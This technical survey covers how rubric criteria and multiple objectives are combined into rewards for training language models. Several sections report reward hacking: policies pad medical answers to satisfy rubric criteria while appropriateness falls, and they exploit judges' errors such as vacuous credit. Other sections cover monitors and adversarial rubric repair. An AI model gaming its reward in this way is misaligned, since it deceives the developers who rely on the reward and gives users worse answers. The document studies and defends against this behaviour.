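In this method, which *Rubrics as Rewards* calls explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion and a formula adds up the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list, including the importance labels, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The researchers got their strongest results overall with implicit aggregation, and found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. With implicit aggregation, however, the judge rather than the developer determines how much "essential" criteria count relative to "optional" ones.

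### Why the easy criteria come first

Let $p_j$ be the chance that the policy's answer meets criterion $j$. With positive weights only, the expected reward under explicit aggregation is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each criterion therefore adds a fixed amount to the reward, equal to its share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same reward as a reminder to drink water if their weights are equal. A small model can already write the reminder, but it does not reliably have the clinical reasoning that the decision requires. This leads to compensation within a rubric, where the policy makes up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones.

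The policy also learns easy criteria faster. If it could adjust its chance $p_j$ of meeting each criterion separately, the gradient towards meeting criterion $j$ would be proportional to $w_j\,p_j(1-p_j)$. The same kind of factor gives questions of middling difficulty more influence in RLOO. A criterion that the policy meets half the time would get about five times the gradient of an equally weighted one that it meets 5% of the time. There is also a 66% chance that no answer in a group of eight meets the harder criterion, in which case its weight has no effect on the advantages.

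An answer that meets every criterion still gets the highest reward, so leaving out the important advice is not optimal. But the policy may fill its answers with easy material long before it learns to meet the harder criteria, and the extra material may do harm that the rubric doesn't penalize.

*Focal Reward* tries to correct the order in which a model learns the criteria by changing their weights during training. For each criterion, it estimates the share $P_k$ of the maximum score that the best-rewarded answers already reach. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P_k)^2$ and rescales all the weights to keep their total. A criterion at 40% of its maximum gets 36 times the multiplier of one at 90%. The weights used in training therefore match the developer's stated weights only when all criteria are equally far from their maximum. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model,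 the method raised the average over six benchmarks from 43.5 to 45.7.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measures how compensation affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on model-written rubrics, without a KL penalty, and repeated each main run with three random seeds. They then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which they kept out of training.

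Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires a referral concise enough not to distract the user from seeking care.

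The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
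| Weighted sum, KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$ | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

One run tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicate and formatting criteria, and penalised needless tests. It didn't help, which is discouraging for attempts to fix a rubric by adjusting its weights. A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

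The choice of judge doesn't explain the fall either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another (a balanced F1 score of 0.62 against 0.65), though it does worse on complex responses. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different developer, gave much lower scores but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order, and the appropriateness score it gave also fell after training, from 33.7 to 14.4. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they picked a winner.

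The control for length is less conclusive. Cutting the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, but at 6,800 characters they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The runs that came closest to the untrained model's appropriateness also produced answers under 5,000 characters. But length can't be the whole explanation, because implicit aggregation produced far longer answers than the run with half the length limit and scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness.

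### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group earns its combined weight only if every criterion in it holds:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$. The car-accident rubric splits into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Mentioning whiplash now earns nothing unless the answer also meets every other criterion in the causes group. Suppose a group has five criteria, and an answer meets each of the first four half the time, independently of the others. Meeting the fifth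 then raises the expected reward by only a sixteenth of the group's weight. If the answer meets each of the first four 90% of the time, the increase is about two-thirds of the group's weight.

A model also rewrites each group as a short description. The description ends with a failure clause, which specifies an error that voids the whole group, such as presenting the accident as non-urgent. The judge then returns one verdict per group.

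This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, and coverage rose as well. At 36.8, appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, because the reward still sums the groups' scores, so adding material can still increase it. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$), ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, which may be the better compromise.

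It is unclear whether the "all must hold" rule caused the improvement. In medicine, implicit aggregation did as well as the rule, and so did a version that gave each group partial credit. In all of these methods, no single criterion earns a fixed reward on its own. The rule also weakened the training signal when all criteria were in one group, because in about two-thirds of the sampled sets of answers, every answer received the same reward and therefore zero advantage. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, regrouping the criteria with their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewriting recovered 7.5.

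Plain fine-tuning also did better on the medical measures. Training the same model to imitate answers picked for their high rubric scores gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and a HealthBench score of 35.1, against 34.7 on HealthBench for ProRubric. However, the fine-tuned model lost about five points on two multiple-choice tests, one of medicine and one of science. The results show that a rubric can pick out good answers, and that the damage comes from optimising against the rubric for many steps.

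### A faulty sum or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal earlier in 2026 and attribute it to what rubrics leave out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical prompts with a strong judge. Judges from three model families preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric. Without the rubric, judges from the same families preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

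They traced this to an imbalance in the criteria. In the 500 rubrics they classified, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% to criteria that checked that statements were true or that something undesirable was absent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

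*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment that bears on both explanations, in which every rubric gained one criterion: the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping the original criteria did. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1. The combined gain was almost the sum of the separate gains, so both explanations seem to be partly right. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria, so some of its gain comes from training closer to the test.

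The collapse also depends on the subject. Training with a weighted sum lowered scores on a shared set of four appropriateness criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Gates and dependencies

A simpler way to stop compensation is to make some criteria compulsory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label criteria for questions about images as essential or additional. They set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their method beat training on a correctness check by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks. However, it also used exact checks for some criteria and hid the reference values from the model that extracted the answers, so the penalty may have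 contributed little to the gain. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) use a milder penalty to train models that operate software tools. Breaking a non-negotiable rule lowers only the score for the aspect it belongs to, such as safe tool use.

In direct comparisons, hard gates have mostly scored lower than weighted sums. In *Focal Reward*, a veto rule averaged 40.2 on the 7-billion-parameter model and a rule based on the lowest-scoring criterion averaged 40.6, while a sum with equal weights averaged 43.5. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* also found that hard gating scored more than two points below a sum on both models it tested.

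Judge errors probably explain part of this. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each satisfied criterion, an answer that meets five essential criteria has a 23% chance of scoring zero. In a weighted sum, the answer loses only the points for the criteria wrongly failed. But these comparisons relied heavily on benchmarks such as HealthBench and WritingBench, which award points for criteria much as the training reward does, so they could easily miss the kind of harm that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected with held-out criteria.

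*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* proposes a softer rule, GEAR, for criteria that depend on one another. Credit for using evidence well, for example, makes sense only if the facts are right. A model draws up the dependencies for each rubric before training, and the reward then discounts a criterion when its prerequisites look doubtful:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

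Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of its prerequisites, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. GEAR sets this share to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.2 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence criterion. A plain sum counts the 0.9 in full, a hard gate counts nothing, and GEAR counts $0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.32$.

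On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GEAR averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum and 64.0 for hard gating. Results on a Llama model were similar. GEAR needs a correct map of the dependencies between criteria, and it has no effect on independent criteria, so a response that repeats that the user was in a car accident would still earn the points for doing so.

### Stated weights and effective weights

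Even with a plain sum and no gates, a criterion's influence can differ from its weight, because judges separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, a paper from November, measure this difference as a gap:

$$\Delta_k = m_k - u_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that truly meet it, and $u_k$ is its average score for answers that don't. Meeting the criterion raises the expected reward by $w_k\Delta_k$, apart from any overall scaling, so the effective weight is the stated weight $w_k$ times the gap $\Delta_k$ between the two averages.

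For yes-or-no verdicts, the gap is the share of satisfying answers that the judge passes minus the share of failing answers that it passes. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that list the warning signs and 60% of those that only touch on them. The gap is 0.35, so a stated weight of 10 is effectively 3.5. If the judge passes 95% of satisfying answers and 5% of failing ones on a criterion about whiplash, the gap is 0.90, and a stated weight of 7 is effectively 6.3. The whiplash criterion then counts for more than the warning signs, despite its lower stated weight.

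Fan and colleagues found that rescaling each criterion's scores to equalize all the gaps made the rankings worse, even with the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With a Mistral-7B judge's continuous scores on a dataset called PointRubric, the share of groups with every pair of answers in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With yes-or-no verdicts, it fell less, from 31.41% to 30.70%.

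They split the difference in reward between two answers into three parts: the difference if all gaps were equal, the effect of unequal gaps, and noise. Unequal gaps can help or hurt the ranking. Suppose answer A meets two criteria with gaps of 10 each, and answer B meets one with a gap of 30. B gets the higher expected reward, 30 against 20, even though A meets more criteria. If A had met the criterion with the large gap, the unequal gaps would have widened its lead. In their data, the judge ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the unequal gaps favoured the better answer and 86.44% when they favoured the worse one.

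Rescaling removes this effect, but it also divides the noise by the gap. The judge can often barely assess a criterion with a small gap, so enlarging its scores mostly enlarges the errors. Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores, using the typical high and low scores in each group of answers as limits, so that no single criterion can dominate. Clipping produced the best rankings among the methods they compared.

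These tests treat all criteria as equally important and count the answer that meets more of them as better, so they don't show how to make a stated weight of 10 count twice as much as one of 5. A developer who needs that could measure the gaps on a small labelled sample and rewrite the criteria that the judge assesses badly, which reduces the error instead of amplifying it.

### When the judge is wrong

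In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe an error they call vacuous credit, in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer contains nothing the criterion requires. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

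In a test of how common this is, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers from training that had each earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that justified the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content, the two models gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some edited answers may still have hinted at the missing content, but the verdicts clearly depended too little on that content.

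One such error can reverse an update. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.2 of the first reward is unearned. The first answer is 0.1 above the mean, so training makes it more likely. With the correct reward of 0.4, it would be 0.05 below the new mean of 0.45, and training would make it less likely. Fan and Yoon therefore ask the judge to score whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and they use the lowest of the three scores. Their full method, which also revises the rubrics during training, improved accuracy on a medical question set by 6 to 20 points.

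Policies also learn to exploit a judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, including passing a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. This mistake is a particular risk for conjunctive groups, which require the judge to confirm many things at once.

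Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges, and had three frontier models score the results. Models trained with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B as judge scored within one point, on average, of those trained with the best judge in each setting. Gemma cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 grading one criterion at a time. A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well it worked in training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20.

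These findings conflict less than they appear to. Cheap judges are not necessarily weak, and Plesner and colleagues also found that very weak judges did harm, with one leaving the smallest model scoring lower than it did before training. GRPO also cancels any error that raises the rewards of all the answers to a prompt equally, so only errors that differ between answers affect the update. An overall agreement rate doesn't measure those errors.

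The size of the loss is similar too. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. If training with the weak judge had stopped at step 200, the loss would have been 2.3 points, within the one to three points that Plesner and colleagues report for their inexpensive choices. But by step 450, the weak-judge model had lost a quarter of its improvement, while its training reward kept rising.

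Some disagreement remains. Fan and Yoon found that scores from a panel of stronger judges fell during HealthBench training even when GPT-5.4-mini was the training judge. However, their panel gave credit only when all three members agreed, and the two sets of training experiments had no judge in common. Plesner and colleagues scored their models with the same kind of rubric they trained on. A better judge can't detect what a rubric leaves out, so their results don't contradict *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

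Developers who use a cheap judge can watch for exploitation by having a stronger judge periodically grade a sample of answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge does not. It also randomly omits criteria during training to make the rubric harder to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into a judge to test whether a monitor detects when exploitation begins.

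### Testing a rubric before training

A developer can find many of these faults before training. The quickest check is to add up the weights by type. If nine-tenths of the weight is on criteria that reward including content, as in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the reward strongly favors longer responses.

The next check is to edit some answers and see how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The reward changes below are in points out of 100.

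| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The paraphrase provides a baseline by showing how much the reward changes when the meaning doesn't. Relative to that baseline, the weighted sum rose substantially when an answer mentioned a term, but barely fell when it included a risky test or lost its main advice. An answer that lost its most important sentence and gained a technical term could score about six points higher. The remedy, ProRubric, also has a weakness, since it deducted only 2.2 points for deleting the main advice.

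Edits like these aren't enough to predict the outcome of training. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing, yet the writing model became more appropriate with training. The edits are more useful for finding particular faults, which can then be fixed by adding a penalty or rewording a criterion. Fan and Yoon's deletion test checks the judge in a similar way. If a response keeps its credit after the content that earned it is removed, the criterion is too vague or the judge too lenient.

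*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for faults in rubrics. One model writes a poor answer that earns full marks, another checks that the answer is defective, and a third revises the rubric to catch the defect without losing its valid criteria. For example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

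On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Rubrics revised using sample answers that weren't designed to exploit them reached only 72.8%, so most of the gain depended on the attacks. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for all the attacks, quality checks and repairs, so the process can miss any defect that this model doesn't recognise. For medical rubrics, a physician could write some of the attacks.

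## Choosing how several objectives are combined

Helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity matter for every prompt, unlike a rubric, which belongs to one prompt. Developers usually train a separate reward model for each of these objectives, so every answer gets a vector of rewards. The rule they choose for combining these rewards affects which trade-offs the policy can learn, whether anyone can change the trade-off later, and how many models they have to train.

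### What a weighted sum guarantees

Most developers add up the rewards with fixed weights. If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. Lee, Cho and Park note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) that a weight of zero weakens this guarantee. With no weight on brevity, for example, the policy may be wordier than its level of helpfulness requires.

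The guarantee doesn't determine where on the Pareto front the policy ends up. The weights set the rate at which training trades one objective for another. With 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, training gives up as much as three points of harmlessness to gain one point of helpfulness. The result also depends on which trades the model can make. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, warn that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they wanted from these weights.

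Small changes in the weights can also have very uneven effects. Suppose a model can give either a helpful but risky answer, with rewards of (1, 0), or a refusal, with rewards of (0, 1). It starts out equally likely to give each. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives the helpful answer with odds of $e^{(2w-1)/\beta}$. The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.1$.

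| Weight on helpfulness | Share of helpful answers |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% |

A developer who trained eleven models, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would get eight that each almost always do the same thing and only three that mix behaviors.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this by measuring distance along the Pareto front. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the share of the front's length that the policy covers as the weight rises from 0 to $w$. To get $N+1$ evenly spaced policies, a developer should train at the weights

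$$w_n = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n}{N}\right), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

In the example, policies that give the helpful answer 25%, 50% and 75% of the time need weights of about 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555. A developer doesn't normally know $\Phi$ in advance, so SURF trains at a few weights, measures how far apart the results are, and uses those distances to choose better weights for the next round.

### A compromise that no weights select

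Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to come off sleeping tablets quickly, and the model can give three answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, no warnings | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| General advice with warnings | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No weighting of the two rewards selects the general advice, because when the weights add up to 1, the advice always scores 0.45 and either the instructions or the refusal scores at least 0.5. Choosing the response whose lower reward is highest does select the advice.

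A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the model doesn't have to choose a single answer. A policy that gives the full instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives than the (0.45, 0.45) for always giving general advice. Judged by average scores, always giving general advice isn't on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum should exclude it. The same argument applies to any model that can randomise, since mixing the policies on either side of a dent in the front fills it. For training with a KL penalty, Jiang and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of weights.

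The reply is correct about averages, but each person who asks gets only one answer. Half of them would get dangerous instructions and the other half no help, and the refusals wouldn't undo the harm from the instructions. A developer who prefers general advice won't let a good score on one answer make up for a bad score on another. That trade-off is also a form of compensation, but between answers instead of between the criteria in a rubric.

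To get the compromise, the trainer has to take the minimum for each answer before averaging. The coin toss between extremes averages 0.5 on each reward, so the minimum of its averages is 0.5, which still beats 0.45 for general advice. But each answer it produces has a lower reward of 0, so the average of its minimums is 0, while general advice still gets 0.45. Taking the minimum first also gives one number per answer, which RLOO or GRPO can use like any other reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ and all three answers equally likely at the start, the best policy gives general advice 98% of the time under the minimum rule and 23% of the time under a sum with equal weights.

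The minimum rule also has drawbacks. It ranks rewards of (0.46, 0.46) above (0.45, 1), although most people would give up 0.01 on one objective to gain 0.54 on the other. It also requires the rewards to be on comparable scales, and an error in the lowest score directly changes the combined reward. If harmlessness is always the lower score, training gives the model no incentive to become more helpful. Adding a tenth of the ordinary sum to the minimum would reverse the ranking of (0.46, 0.46) over (0.45, 1) and still select general advice in the sleeping-tablet example.

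Another option is to request rewards in a given proportion. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Training on weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, produced policies that mostly pursued one of the two. The paper's method, MOC, also penalises the distance between the average rewards and the requested weights, so a weight of 0.7 on wood sets a target of about 0.7 for the average wood reward. The resulting policies followed the requested proportions closely. However, MOC penalises a reward well above its target just as it does one well below. And because the penalty uses average rewards, a policy that chose randomly between the two extremes could satisfy it.

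### Floors instead of weights

A developer can also maximise one objective and set minimum levels, or floors, for the others. With helpfulness as the main objective and a floor $b$ on harmlessness, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{help}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{harmless}}(\pi) \ge b$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The trainer maximises $J_{\text{help}} + \lambda J_{\text{harmless}}$, usually with a KL penalty, and keeps adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$:

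$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - J_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. While the policy's harmlessness is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and harmlessness counts for more. Once harmlessness exceeds the floor, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero. The multiplier is therefore a weight that is set automatically during training.

In the example with only the helpful answer and the refusal, suppose the developer sets a floor of 0.45 on average harmlessness. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier settles at about 0.98. At 0.8 the policy would refuse only 12% of the time, and at 1.2 it would refuse 88% of the time. Finding the right value by hand would take several training runs, whereas with a floor the developer specifies the requirement directly.

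In Safe RLHF (2023), researchers at Peking University applied this scheme to chatbots. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and raised the multiplier while average harm was above a limit. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does something similar without training reward models. Its method, MOPO, works directly from recorded choices between pairs of answers, with a separate winner for each objective. A floor is then a minimum win rate, such as beating an existing model's answers on harmlessness 60% of the time.

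For a given set of multipliers, MOPO has a closed-form solution much like that of ordinary KL-penalised training. Each answer's starting probability rises with its win rate on the main objective plus $\lambda$ times its win rate on each of the others. The model then learns to imitate the recorded answers, weighted accordingly. Win rates estimated from a finite dataset contain errors, so a policy can appear to meet a floor that it misses. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate of each win rate.

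In practice, Agnihotri and colleagues periodically reset each of MOPO's floors to a set fraction of the win rate that an earlier version of the policy achieved. Their reason is that developers don't know suitable thresholds in advance. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy drops to the floor each time, ten resets lower the floor to 35% of the original win rate. This may be a good way to explore trade-offs, but a developer who has a minimum standard should keep that floor fixed.

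With three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone gave 0.76, −0.42 and −0.23. The closest competitor, PARM, which uses a reward model to guide a frozen language model, scored lower than MOPO on helpfulness (0.31) and humour (0.17) but higher on harmlessness (0.23). In tests with two objectives, many of MOPO's leads were smaller than the standard deviation over five runs.

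Floors are easier to state than weights when a standard already exists, such as the safety level of the current product, or when improvement past some point stops being useful. For example, a developer may want answers under 200 words without caring whether they have 150 or 100. With floors, the developer also doesn't have to decide how many points of harmlessness one point of helpfulness is worth. Weights make more sense when every improvement matters, or when nobody knows what level is achievable. If a floor is out of reach, the multiplier that enforces it keeps rising until the other objectives hardly count. Even when floors are achievable, multiplier methods often satisfy constraints poorly or oscillate, as Agnihotri observes in the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

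A floor on an average also permits the coin toss. In the sleeping-tablet example, leaving the KL penalty aside, the most helpful policy with an average harmlessness of 0.45 gives full instructions 55% of the time and refuses 45% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.55, so it beats general advice. Requiring every answer to score at least 0.45 on harmlessness rules out the instructions and makes general advice the most helpful option. A trainer can approximate this rule by limiting the share of answers that score below 0.45 to, say, 1%. That share is an average, so the same multiplier method works.

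### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights and floors apply the same trade-off everywhere, though humour matters more in a birthday poem than in advice about medicines. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. They start with recorded choices and score each chosen answer with all the reward models. They then convert the scores to weights that add up to 1:

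$$w_k = \frac{e^{\,r_k(x,y_w)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j(x,y_w)/\tau}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $r_k$ is its score on objective $k$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone, and the trainer uses its predictions in a weighted sum.

The reasoning is that people chose the answer because it balanced the objectives well, so its scores should reflect that balance. But a high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective affected the choice. If the chosen and rejected answers are equally honest, honesty can't explain the choice, yet it may still get the largest weight.

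The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero points of the preference scores. If a chosen answer scores 2 on honesty and 1 on helpfulness, the weights with $\tau = 1$ are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 1 to every honesty score changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, even though the predicted choices stay the same. Using the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores would avoid both problems.

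The method still did well in tests. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with four reward models, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Compared with equal weights, predicted weights raised the win rate from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, and from 44.2% to 63.5% on the harder Arena-Hard. Much of the 19-point gain on Arena-Hard reflects how badly equal weighting worked in this experiment, since the equal-weights model did worse there than the model that had only learned from example answers (48.5%). PPO with a single reward model scored 39.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 55.3% on Arena-Hard, and the best competing method on these two win rates scored 44.1% and 62.0%.

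Liu and colleagues also present a theorem that adaptive weights are better than fixed ones. It gives a lower bound on the loss under each approach, and the bound for adaptive weights shrinks as training data grows. But a small lower bound doesn't show that the loss itself is small. The theorem also assumes that each prompt has a correct set of weights to recover, which is the point in dispute.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the weight network and the language model together. At each step, the network outputs objective weights for a prompt, and the language model writes answers conditioned on them. The language model then learns to reproduce the 70% of answers with the best scores. The network learns to output weights that make those answers more likely, while staying fairly close to the weights that the reward scores imply.

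In *Meta-Aligner*, the model did worse with weights taken only from reward scores than with random weights, which casts doubt on the earlier method. Liu and colleagues had found in *Preference Orchestrator* that predicted weights beat randomly sampled ones on both helpfulness (2.10 against 2.00) and harmlessness (0.57 against 0.34). The two experiments used different models, and *Preference Orchestrator* took its scores from answers that people had chosen, while *Meta-Aligner* took them from the policy's own answers. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same data, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

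With either method, the trade-off for a given prompt depends on the choices in the training data and the scales of the reward models rather than on anyone's explicit decision. In *Meta-Aligner*, it also depends on which weights the current policy can easily follow. Developers therefore lose some of the control that explicit weights gave them. They can recover some of it by recording the average weights for each topic and overriding those that look wrong, for example by setting a minimum weight on harmlessness for medical prompts. This leaves open whose preferences those limits should reflect.

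### Choosing the weights after training

Users may want different trade-offs from the same product, and training a model for each trade-off is expensive. Several methods therefore let a user or developer choose the objectives' weights after training.

Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and takes a weighted average of their parameters. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times its value in the helpfulness model plus 0.3 times its value in the harmlessness model. The models must share an architecture and a starting point. The merged model is never trained for the chosen weights, so its quality depends on how well averaging the parameters works. Bone Soups, a later version, trains the models on mixtures of objectives, such as 0.7 helpfulness and 0.3 harmlessness, instead of single objectives, and adjusts the merging weights to match.

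Rewards-in-Context needs only one model. It writes each example answer's reward scores into the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the answer. A user can then request an answer by giving target scores, such as 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. To turn a user's weights into targets, the developer has to know the range of each reward, and some targets may be impossible to reach together. Xu and colleagues found that asking this model for more of an objective sometimes produced less of it. Lee and colleagues found that its performance collapsed when they scored its answers with reward models that hadn't been used in training.

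Another approach is to write the weights into the prompt and train on many different weightings. For each prompt, the trainer samples a set of weights, adds an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewards the answer with the corresponding weighted sum. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed schemes for sampling the weights. The scheme that favoured balanced weights worked best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

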